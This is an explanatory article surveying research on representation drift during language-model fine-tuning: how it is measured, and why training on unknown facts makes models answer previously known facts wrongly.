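# Representation drift in fine-tuned language models and its effect on reducing hallucinations

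## What is representation drift, and which errors count as hallucinations?

Representation drift is the change that fine-tuning causes in a language model's internal representations of the same text. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller body of data, usually to teach it a format, a subject or a manner of answering. It also affects how the model represents text that was not in that data. Researchers study drift partly because of hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements. A model can answer a question correctly before fine-tuning on other material and get the same question wrong afterward. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that drift and such errors occur together. That evidence comes from one research group and from models with at most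 8 billion parameters (trainable numbers), which is small for 2026.

### From a question to an answer

A language model given the question "Which country is Milan in?" first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. A common name may be one token, but a rare name is split into several, some of which also occur in other names.

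The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position separately. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state, or representation. By the middle layers, the hidden state at "Milan" tends to hold information about the city as well as the word, which is why Kaplan and colleagues measured drift in those layers.

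At the end of the question, the model turns the last hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(y) = exp(s(y)) / Σ exp(s(z)), where s(y) is the logit of token y and the sum runs over all tokens z.

If the model gives "Italy" a probability of 0.9, it will usually print "Italy". The model stores this fact in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that every input shares, which produce a high probability for "Italy" when the input is this question. It doesn't store a sentence about Milan.

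### Why fine-tuning moves facts it never mentions

Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning then continues from those weights. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply example answers and training makes them more probable. Preference training uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the one marked as better relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can be used with any of these methods and trains fewer parameters. It freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. The hidden states still change, even though W does not, because adding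 BA changes the layer's output.

Suppose the fine-tuning data places "Bergadena" in Greece. Kaplan and colleagues made up this city by joining pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena. Consider a single layer that computes h = Wx, and write b for its input when the text mentions Bergadena and m for its input when the text mentions Milan. One training step on Bergadena adds the correction η g bᵀ to W, where η is the step size and g is the direction in which the training pushes the output. Milan was not in the data. Its hidden state moves anyway, by

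Δh = η g (b · m).

The product b · m measures how similar the two inputs are. If they have nothing in common, the product is zero and Milan's representation doesn't change. If the network represents the two names similarly, Milan's representation moves in the same direction as Bergadena's. A real model has many layers and nonlinear steps, so the formula is only a sketch, but it shows that untrained inputs drift because all inputs pass through the same weights.

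Two instruments come up constantly in this research. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states while leaving the model itself alone, for instance to predict from the hidden state at "Milan" whether the word names a city. If it succeeds on new examples, the information was available in the representation, though the model may make no use of it. KL divergence compares two probability distributions, usually a model's outputs before and after training:

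KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)].

If the probability of "Italy" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the combined probability of all other answers rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the KL divergence is about 0.23 (in natural logarithms). The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping them changes the result, here to about 0.31. KL divergence compares the model's outputs, so it can give different results from probes, which examine the model's internal representations.

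### A second use of the term, and some history

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, use "representation drift" for changes in hidden states caused by a longer prompt, without any training. They gave six open models questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and added a snippet of text to the prompt in each of 15 rounds. After each round they compared the hidden state at the end of the prompt with the one for the question alone. Drift from fine-tuning is instead measured by keeping the input the same and changing the weights. Both the distance between hidden states and the share of answers flagged as hallucinations rose, then levelled off after five to seven rounds. The bar for flagging was low, since any one of three automatic detectors was enough and one of them flags any name or number missing from the reference answers.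 The share of flagged answers was already around 0.8 or 0.9 at the start. The finding is also limited to long prompts, whose effects disappear in a new conversation, while drift from fine-tuning lasts until someone changes the weights again.

Early work on drift across training was fairly reassuring. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a 12-layer text encoder from Google, on three language tasks. The changes were mostly in the top layers, though training on grammatical parsing also changed layers as low as the fourth or fifth. The performance of probes for linguistic features usually fell by only 0.5 to 2%, and representations changed much less for ordinary Wikipedia sentences than for sentences from the training domain. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, also found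 that fine-tuning largely preserved the spatial arrangement of the data points. But *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, by Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), reported damage in image classifiers. Across ten datasets, training the whole network gave 85% accuracy on familiar kinds of images, against 83% for training the final layer alone, but 59% against 66% on unfamiliar kinds. They explain that training shifts the features of inputs resembling the training data and leaves other features closer to where they were, so the final layer adapts to the shifted features and works less well on the rest. On this account, the inputs harmed are those whose features moved less, so more drift does not necessarily mean more damage.

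Outputs and representations need not change together either. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on an artificial grammar, deleted some of its rules, and fine-tuned the models on text that followed the remaining ones. The models soon stopped producing the deleted constructions, but their hidden states for a deleted construction and its permitted synonyms stayed nearly identical for orders of magnitude more training steps before drifting apart. The time until the output changed scaled with 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time until the representations changed scaled with 1/η². This is expected if a steady push changes the output and accumulated random noise changes the representations.

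An 8-layer model pretrained on English and French behaved in much the same way when Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it on English alone. French disappeared from its output well before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only afterwards. Until they did, the model recovered French immediately when training included French text again. These experiments suppressed a way of writing and did not test facts, and in two existing code models, output changed before representations only in limited cases. Still, they suggest that a changed answer does not reliably show that the representation behind the original answer is gone.

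### Three errors under one name

Current definitions of hallucination are broad. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) counts content as hallucinated if it is factually unsupported, internally inconsistent or contradicted by available evidence. This definition groups together errors that need to be distinguished for fine-tuning.

The widest category is a false statement of any kind, whatever its cause. To count these, a tester needs only the correct answers.

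An invented answer is a narrower kind of error, in which the model gives a specific reply to a question it was never able to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday in day-month format and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

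Factual forgetting is a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, such as placing Milan in Greece. Kaplan and colleagues use the word "hallucination" only for this error. To count such errors, they tested the model before fine-tuning by asking each question repeatedly with different examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. "Known" therefore describes the model's answers and doesn't establish what its weights contain. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, distinguishes facts that are scarce in the training data from facts that are present but that the model fails to retrieve, though a wrong answer alone doesn't show which is the cause.

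A method can improve one of these counts and worsen another. Consider a change that makes a model decline more often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Declines to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

The model that abstains more often makes about a third as many false statements and gives slightly fewer right answers. The table compares different models, so it does not isolate the effect of any one method. But if fine-tuning produced such a shift, the model might answer "I don't know" to some questions it previously got right, and a tester who looks only at accuracy would record those answers as forgotten.

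Teaching a model facts it lacks shows the opposite pattern. In the main experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, standard fine-tuning on a mixture of known and unknown facts raised accuracy on the unknown ones to about 95%, but accuracy on known facts left out of the training data ended at 78%, compared with 96% after training without the unknown facts. At those rates, a model tested on 50 newly taught facts and 50 old ones would go from 50 wrong answers to about 14. That is a large improvement by the broad count, but the model used to answer about 11 of those 14 correctly.

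A method that protects old facts can also fail to teach new ones. When the same group trained only the attention weights, the model's accuracy on the held-out known facts was 93%, but it learned just 1% of the new facts. Since every training example contained an answer, such a model will presumably keep inventing answers when asked about the other 99%.

### Hallucinations that owe nothing to fine-tuning

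Many false statements are there before fine-tuning begins. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce them even from a text collection without a single error. Their proof compares two tasks: generating valid statements, and sorting statements into valid and invalid. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can do the sorting too, by accepting whatever it rates above a threshold. Poor sorting therefore implies a minimum rate of false generation:

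error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error) − |V|/|E| − δ.

V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of V to E is tiny. The term δ measures miscalibration at the threshold, which is the gap between the probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their actual frequency. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small. The remaining term, the sorting error, has to be large for facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, which can't be inferred from their name. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data occur exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

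They also name other sources. Some models are poorly suited to a task: DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", plausibly because it received the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, while a related model that spelled the word out counted correctly. Models also repeat mistakes from their training text. Hallucination is still not inevitable, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no false statements, though it would be useless and badly calibrated.

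Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors survive later training meant to remove them because benchmarks reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeated the argument in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The remedy proposed in 2025 is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, the deduction is 9 points, and answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%. This part of the argument concerns training after pretraining, but it depends on what developers reward and does not require representation drift.

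Neither explanation fits the Milan example well. Kalai and colleagues themselves observe that large models seldom err on facts repeated often in their training text, and Milan's country is such a fact. If a model answered correctly before fine-tuning and says "Greece" afterwards, rarity in the pretraining data cannot fully explain the error.

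## How is drift measured, and what can the measures miss?

To see whether fine-tuning moved the representation of Milan, a researcher runs the same question through the model before and after training and compares the two hidden states at "Milan". The simplest comparison uses the angle between them. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Mean cosine drift averages the shortfall from 1 over a set of test inputs:

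mean drift = average over x of [1 − cos(h₀(x), h₁(x))].

Here h₀(x) and h₁(x) are the hidden states for input x before and after training, at the same layer and token. If training makes the vector longer without changing its direction, the measured drift is zero.

Kaplan and colleagues tracked this quantity alongside neighbourhood change, which compares the test inputs with one another:

neighbourhood change = average over pairs x, x′ of |cos(h₁(x), h₁(x′)) − cos(h₀(x), h₀(x′))|.

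They average over every ordered pair in a random sample, including each input paired with itself. Self-pairs always contribute zero, so the result is slightly lower than an average over distinct pairs. Their "mean targeted drift" pairs held-out known facts with newly taught ones and drops the absolute value, so a positive result means the old names moved closer to the new ones and a negative result means they moved away.

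Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also rests on pairwise similarities. Put the hidden states for n inputs into the rows of a matrix, X before training and Y after it, and subtract the mean from each column. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The idea, as *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) explains it, is to measure how similar every pair of examples is within each network and then compare the two sets of similarities. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and here a high value means little change.

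The change in covariance is a cruder summary. A covariance matrix Σ = XᵀX/(n − 1) measures how strongly each pair of dimensions varies together, and the shift is the size of the difference, ‖Σ₁ − Σ₀‖₂. *Exploring Two-Phase Continual Instruction Fine-tuning for Multilingual Adaptation in Large Language Models* (Aggarwal, Damle and colleagues, 2024) uses it to study why models lose ability in English after multilingual training. Unusually, each row of X is a layer's average hidden state over many English prompts, so the matrix describes variation between layers rather than between inputs. This gives one matrix per model, and the main text doesn't explain clearly how the plotted layer-by-layer curves are derived from it.

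Aggarwal and colleagues found that a larger shift accompanied a drop in English performance. They trained two English-tuned versions of Mistral-7B on the same multilingual instructions. The version whose earlier training data differed more from those instructions showed three to four times as much variation as the other, and its average English score fell from 0.449 to 0.332. The other version's score rose from 0.343 to 0.371. However, the version that declined also started with a higher score, so its score had more room to fall.

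### Three vectors and two changes

Let A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1) be the hidden states for three cities. Suppose training either rotates all three by 30 degrees or moves only B, to (0.6, 0.8).

| Measure | All three rotate | Only B moves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine drift | 0.134 | 0.013 |
| Neighbourhood change (distinct pairs) | 0 | 0.133 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.95 |
| Covariance shift (over the three inputs) | 0.24 | 0.03 |
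| B's nearest neighbour | still A | C instead of A |

The rotation gives every vector a drift of 1 − cos 30° = 0.134 but doesn't change the angles between them. When only B moves, its cosine with its old position is 0.96, so its drift is 0.04 and the average drift over the three vectors is 0.013. But its cosine with A falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and its cosine with C rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If B represents Milan, A another Italian city and C a Greek city, Milan is now closer to the Greek city than to the Italian one.

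Mean drift is therefore ten times larger for the change that preserved every relation between the cities. Later layers may cancel such a rotation entirely. If the next layer computed Wh, and training turned h into Rh and W into WRᵀ, it now computes WRᵀRh = Wh, exactly as before. If the later layers do not adjust, the same rotation could make many answers wrong, and neighbourhood change would still be zero. The size of drift therefore does not show how harmful it is. Kaplan and colleagues measured mean drifts of roughly 0.05 to 0.11 during factual training, all smaller than the rotation's mean drift in this example.

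When the rows are inputs, the covariance shift also misses any change in which vector belongs to which input. If training swapped the vectors for Milan and Athens, the covariance matrix would stay the same.

CKA can overstate or understate similarity. When hidden states have many more dimensions than there are test inputs, CKA is near 1 even for unrelated random data, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost all at right angles to one another, which makes both sets of similarities look alike. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses a corrected version. CKA can also fall sharply after a minor change. In an experiment described in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), moving a single input in one of two identical sets of representations brought CKA almost to zero, yet the classes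 remained as easy to separate as before. Rescaling or duplicating features can lower CKA too, according to *Contravariance Theory* (2026). CKA values also have no intuitive meaning, as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 does not translate into any number of wrong answers.

### Testing what the model can still use

Functional tests measure whether information in a hidden state is still usable. In one such test, probe transfer, a researcher trains a probe on the old model's hidden states, for example to separate true statements from false ones, and applies it unchanged to the new model. If the probe's accuracy holds, the information is still there in the same form. If its accuracy falls, the researcher trains a fresh probe on the new model. If that probe succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on, the information is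 still there but in a different form.

A probe can fail to transfer even when the model has lost no information, which is why the fresh probe matters. In the three-vector example, a probe that subtracts the second coordinate from the first gives A and B positive scores (1 and 0.2) and C a negative one (−1). After the 30-degree rotation, B scores about −0.53, so the old probe misclassifies it, but a probe rotated by the same angle would classify all three vectors correctly.

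Patching tests whether the model itself can use a hidden state. Suppose that, when asked which country Milan is in, the old model answers "Italy" and the new one answers "Greece". The researcher records the old model's hidden state at the word "Milan" in one layer, copies it into the new model at the same layer and position, and lets the remaining layers run. If the answer returns to "Italy", the new model's later layers can still turn the old representation into the right answer, and the fault probably arose at or below that layer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the old model's later layers can get "Italy" from the new representation.

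A failed patch is harder to interpret. The later layers may have changed, or other tokens may already have picked up information about Milan from lower layers that the patch did not touch. The copied state may also be in the wrong coordinates, if training rotated the new model's representations. Model stitching can undo such a rotation by training a small layer to connect the lower part of one network to the upper part of the other, but that layer may also learn part of the task itself.

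### Splitting a hidden state into features

Cosine similarity can stay high even when what a vector encodes changes a lot. If training moves a hidden state from (10, 1) to (10, −1), the cosine between the two is 0.98, so the drift, measured as one minus the cosine, is only 0.02. But if the large component is common to all inputs and the small one carries the information, training has reversed that information.

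Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer a finer view. An SAE is a small network that researchers train to rebuild hidden states from a few directions, which they choose from a long learned list. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, used a version that computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The encoder matrix W_enc gives each feature (an entry in the list) a score for the hidden state x. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder W_dec multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results. The b terms are constant offsets. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to respond to something recognisable, such as Python code.

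To measure drift, researchers freeze an SAE and encode hidden states from before and after the training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) subtracts each feature's average activation at the start from its average at the end:

Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0).

A positive value means training amplified feature f. But increases and decreases can cancel, so a feature that became stronger on cities and weaker on rivers might show no change. *From Weights to Features* (2026) avoids this by averaging the absolute changes.

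Cosine similarity between a model's hidden states before and after fine-tuning can be much higher than the similarity between their SAE features. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. After 2,000 examples of a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the cosine between old and new hidden states at layer 22 was 0.960, while the cosine between their SAE features was 0.557 (the paper's introduction gives 0.509). After training on refusals of harmful requests, the figures were 0.980 and 0.707. But features in this SAE switch on only above a threshold, so even a small random change to the hidden states would switch some of them on or off, and the gap alone does not show how much of the change is meaningful. The evidence also comes from one small model and one independent researcher.

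### Do new behaviours need new features?

Galichin and colleagues used SAEs to study whether fine-tuning creates new features or changes when existing ones are active. They argue for the latter, which they call feature drift. They compared the base and chat versions of six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth. For each base model and layer, they trained an SAE with 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active at a time.

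Galichin and colleagues tested how well these SAEs rebuilt hidden states not seen in training, using the fraction of variance left unexplained. Switching from web text to chat logs while keeping the base model raised this fraction by about 5%. Replacing the base model with the chat model added another 2 to 3%. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones. The Qwen models showed little loss in any condition, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations already in the models' pretraining data.

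One explanation would be that base and chat models simply have similar hidden states. To test this, they ran 10 million tokens of identical web text through both versions and picked out those where the cosine between the two hidden states was below 0.9. These made up 12.7 to 17.1% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens they computed two ratios:

explained ratio = (squared error of the SAE on the chat state) / (squared distance between chat and base states),

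intersection ratio = (features active in both) / (features active in either).

The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE approximated the chat state better than the base state did. The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 features active in each model, this means roughly 18 to 67 are shared. The paper's interpretation is that the old list of features still describes the chat model, but different features are active.

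Galichin and colleagues then looked for a causal link in Gemma-2-2B, using refusals of harmful requests. The difference between the chat model's average hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions gives a "refusal direction". They approximated this direction by combining the 64 SAE features whose activation rose most on harmful instructions in the chat model. The approximation had a cosine of 0.51 with the true direction. On 100 harmful prompts, removing the approximation from the model's hidden states cut the share of safe responses from 1.0 to about 0.1, much as removing the true direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of 100 harmless prompts. Only 5 of the 64 features picked in the same way from the base model were also in the chat set. Removing the combination of all 64 base-model features left about 0.7 of responses safe, and adding it produced refusals less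 than 5% of the time.

The intervention is good evidence that features already in the base model's list play a part in refusal. The ratios don't fully support the broader claim that fine-tuning recombines old concepts "rather than learning new ones". An explained ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 is easy to reach, since the SAE has access to the chat state it is rebuilding. It also means the SAE's error is 30 to 70% as large as the whole squared distance between the two models, and that error could include new concepts. A cosine of 0.51 likewise accounts for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The base and chat prompts also had different formats, which may explain some of the difference between their feature sets. Galichin and colleagues cite opposing work in which researchers trained one SAE on both models and found features specific to the tuned one, such as those for apologies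 and tool use.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) partly supports this. It reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics produced large shifts in only a small subset of SAE features. However, a frozen list of features cannot show whether new ones appeared, because a new feature would show up only as reconstruction error.

### Layer, token and test inputs

The result of each measure depends on the layer. In the sentence-reasoning experiment, Chopra's feature cosine was 0.874 at layer 7, 0.830 at layer 13 and 0.557 at layer 22. A single direction accounted for 68 to 89% of the variance in the change at layer 7, depending on the task, compared with 17 to 33% at layer 22. Aggarwal and colleagues found that, after training on dissimilar data, covariance shift was high across the layers of Llama-3-8B but rose mainly in the upper layers of Mistral-7B.

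Kaplan and colleagues measured drift at layer 14 of 28. Their probe, which tested whether a name was a city, was unreliable in the middle layers and ordered different kinds of names cleanly only in layers 25 to 28. Cosine similarity gave a consistent order at every layer past the earliest ones. A drift score and a probe score for the same model may therefore describe different layers. The layer also matters for patching, because a patch near the top may come too late, after the old information has already passed to other tokens.

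The choice of token matters because these models process text from left to right. At "Berg", a model can't yet distinguish Bergamo from Bergadena, so Kaplan and colleagues used the last token of each name. When they averaged over all the tokens in a name, every kind of name looked almost equally similar to real cities in the middle layers. Averaging over a whole sentence can also hide drift in a single token. If one token in twelve drifts by 0.12 and the others don't change, the average is 0.01. Chopra averaged over every position, so those cosines are hard to compare with the drift that Kaplan and colleagues measured. Transferring a probe or patching a state also requires using the same token position in both models.

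The choice of test inputs can affect measured drift more than the training does. In the SAE experiments by Galichin and colleagues, switching from web text to chat logs reduced reconstruction accuracy about twice as much as switching from the base to the chat model. Neighbourhood change depends on which other inputs are in the sample. If Milan alone moves among 1,000 names, only 0.2% of the ordered pairs change, so the average barely changes. CKA has the opposite problem, since one extreme input can dominate the score. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) describes a pointwise version of kernel alignment that gives each input its own score, which makes isolated changes easier to find.

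Probes also need varied inputs. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports that representations with similar probe accuracy on familiar data often differ widely on unfamiliar data. Known facts are the most relevant inputs for factual forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues measured drift on those, while Aggarwal and colleagues used general English instructions and Galichin and colleagues used web text and chat logs.

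## Why does learning new facts make a model get old ones wrong?

By 2023 several researchers suspected that fine-tuning a model on new facts teaches it to hallucinate. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this under controlled conditions in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

Their procedure for sorting facts, SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), is the one that Kaplan and colleagues later used to class facts as known or unknown. Before any fine-tuning, Gekhman and colleagues put each question to PaLM 2-S, the middle one of five sizes of a Google model, in ten rounds, each time after four randomly chosen questions and answers of the same kind. In each round they took one greedy answer, which uses the most probable token at every step, and 16 sampled answers, in which less probable tokens also get a chance. The resulting 170 answers determine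 the category:

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always right | any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes right | any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | never right | sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
| Unknown | never right | never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

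The questions came from EntityQuestions, a set built from Wikidata entries such as birthplaces, capitals and record labels. About 24% were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. These labels are estimates, but they seem accurate. An answer had to match the reference exactly to count as correct, and when Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that failed to match, 90 were wrong. Fine-tuned models later got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right, so the category can't have contained many facts the model already knew.

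### Slow to learn, then harmful

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 questions with answers and varied the share of Unknown questions. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on each set for 50 epochs (passes through the data), long enough for it to reproduce every training answer. No subject or answer from the training sets appeared in the test questions, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

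The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. Its test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it reproduced most of the known training answers but few of the Unknown ones. Up to that point the Unknown examples did almost no harm, and removing them from the training set barely changed the result. The harm came later, as the model memorised them. A straight-line fit to the results after each epoch gave

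test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (Unknown examples learned / all examples),

which accounts for 86% of the variance. If half the training set is Unknown, the formula puts the cost of memorising that half at about 4 points. In the experiment accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end.

The losses were uneven, which the overall figures don't show. A third of the test questions were Unknown from the start, so the model could not get worse on them. The largest loss came from training on Unknown examples alone, where accuracy on HighlyKnown questions was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 epochs. With a natural mixture of the four categories, about one-third of it Unknown, accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 95.5%. In this model, reliably known facts therefore survived long training on the mixture.

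Training on only the most familiar facts wasn't the best choice either. The model answered 43.6% of all test questions correctly after training on MaybeKnown facts, compared with 40.5% after training on HighlyKnown facts. Most of the difference came from the MaybeKnown test questions, where its accuracy was 69.9% compared with 60.1%.

### The replication in open models

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download, mainly Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Zorik Gekhman is an author of both papers, so the replication is not fully independent. The team kept only the two extreme categories, with 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from four relations: a place's country, a place's capital, a work's language, and a work's country of origin.

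The model learned the question format within one or two epochs, and its accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93%. As it began to learn the unknown facts, held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points, then levelled off once it had learned them. There was no such drop when the model was trained on the known facts alone.

The way HighlyKnown facts were selected explains only a few of the missing points. A fact counts as HighlyKnown if the model got it right in all 20 trials, and some of those facts would fail on a twenty-first. Any retest will find a few losses for this reason, even without fine-tuning. The control model, which was trained without unknown facts, scored about 96% on the same retest.

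Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B followed the same course with somewhat smaller losses. Their held-out accuracy ended at 85 to 86%, 11 to 12 points below the runs without unknown facts. That is still much more than the 2.5 points that PaLM 2-S lost with the natural mixture. Besides using different models, Kaplan and colleagues used about four times as many unknown facts and a learning rate five times as high, and these differences could explain the larger losses.

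Accuracy fell more on partly known facts in all three models. On MaybeKnown questions outside the training data, it fell from about 64% to 43% in the 1.5B model, from 63% to 45% in Llama and from 68% to 49% in the larger Qwen. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the larger drop to weaker encoding of these facts. If the right answer is only slightly more likely than the alternatives, a small disturbance can change the output.

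WeaklyKnown facts were an exception to this pattern. The 1.5B model's accuracy on them started at 15 to 17% and ended at about 14% after the mixed training, but at only 4 to 5% after training on known facts alone. Gekhman and colleagues had found something similar in PaLM 2-S. At its best stopping point, that model got 9.0% of WeaklyKnown questions right after training on HighlyKnown facts and 14.1% after training on the natural mixture. Leaving unknown facts out of the data and training only on what a model knows best therefore seems to make it worse at retrieving facts it barely knows.

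It is less clear how much of this applies to ordinary fine-tuning data, where facts are scattered through instructions and replies. Kaplan and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. Accuracy on known facts rose from 82% to 87%, then fell to just under 80%. The final accuracy was 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 points below the starting accuracy, a difference of about six of the 229 test questions. Even so, according to Gekhman and colleagues, the Llama 3 team guarded against the risk by making sure that its instruction data agreed with what the pretrained model had already learned.

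### Habit, storage or interference

There are three main explanations for the lost answers, and they make different predictions about which facts should suffer.

According to the habit explanation, supervised fine-tuning rewards the model for answering regardless of what it knows, because the training data usually gives an answer to every question, including those the model can't answer. Gekhman and colleagues list several people who had conjectured this, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman in a 2023 talk.

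Gekhman and colleagues also found some support for this explanation. They kept seven relations out of training, and memorising Unknown facts lowered accuracy on those by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the trained relations. For example, a model that memorised the locations of obscure places became worse at naming the founders of companies. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had learned a general tendency to give answers with no basis in its knowledge.

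A further experiment replaced the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered was 61.8% both at the best stopping point and after 50 epochs, so the late decline disappeared. However, the share of questions it answered fell from 58.7% to 55.6%.

Both results can be explained without habit. Once all the Unknown questions have the same answer, the model no longer has thousands of separate facts to store, so the decline would also vanish if storing those facts had caused it. The damage to other relations was less than half as large, as expected if the damage depends on how similar the questions and subjects are.

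Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, give the habit a more exact form. Suppose a model struggles to learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question. It can still reduce its training loss by learning which answers such questions get on the whole. Its best guess is the distribution

P_unf = the P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ),

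where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target for example i and L is the training loss. This guess is the same whatever the question. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model falls back on it when a new question is unfamiliar.

One experiment tested this on Llama 2 7B using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. In the training data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while the answers to familiar ones were spread evenly over all four letters. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model's predictions came to an even split between B and C. When the answers to all training questions were spread evenly, its predictions on less familiar test questions moved towards an even split among all four letters.

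In an experiment on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, researchers trained a model to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar training questions. The model then abstained more often as test questions became less familiar. When the researchers instead assigned that answer to the same number of randomly chosen questions, abstention no longer depended on familiarity. The effect therefore depends on which questions have that answer, not just on how many do.

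Reinforcement learning gave similar results. Kang and colleagues awarded 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing could not score worse than abstaining, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, it increasingly abstained.

The storage explanation is that a model has limited room, so new facts push out old ones. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured that room by training models from scratch on invented biographies and calculating the minimum number of bits needed to express what each model had learned. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English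 textbooks contain combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter and gives the range as 2 to 4.

These measurements concern how much a model can hold. Using them to explain forgetting requires a further assumption, that a full model has to lose old facts to make room for new ones. If so, Kaplan and colleagues expect the losses to be spread broadly over old facts and to grow with the number of new ones, whatever the new ones are about.

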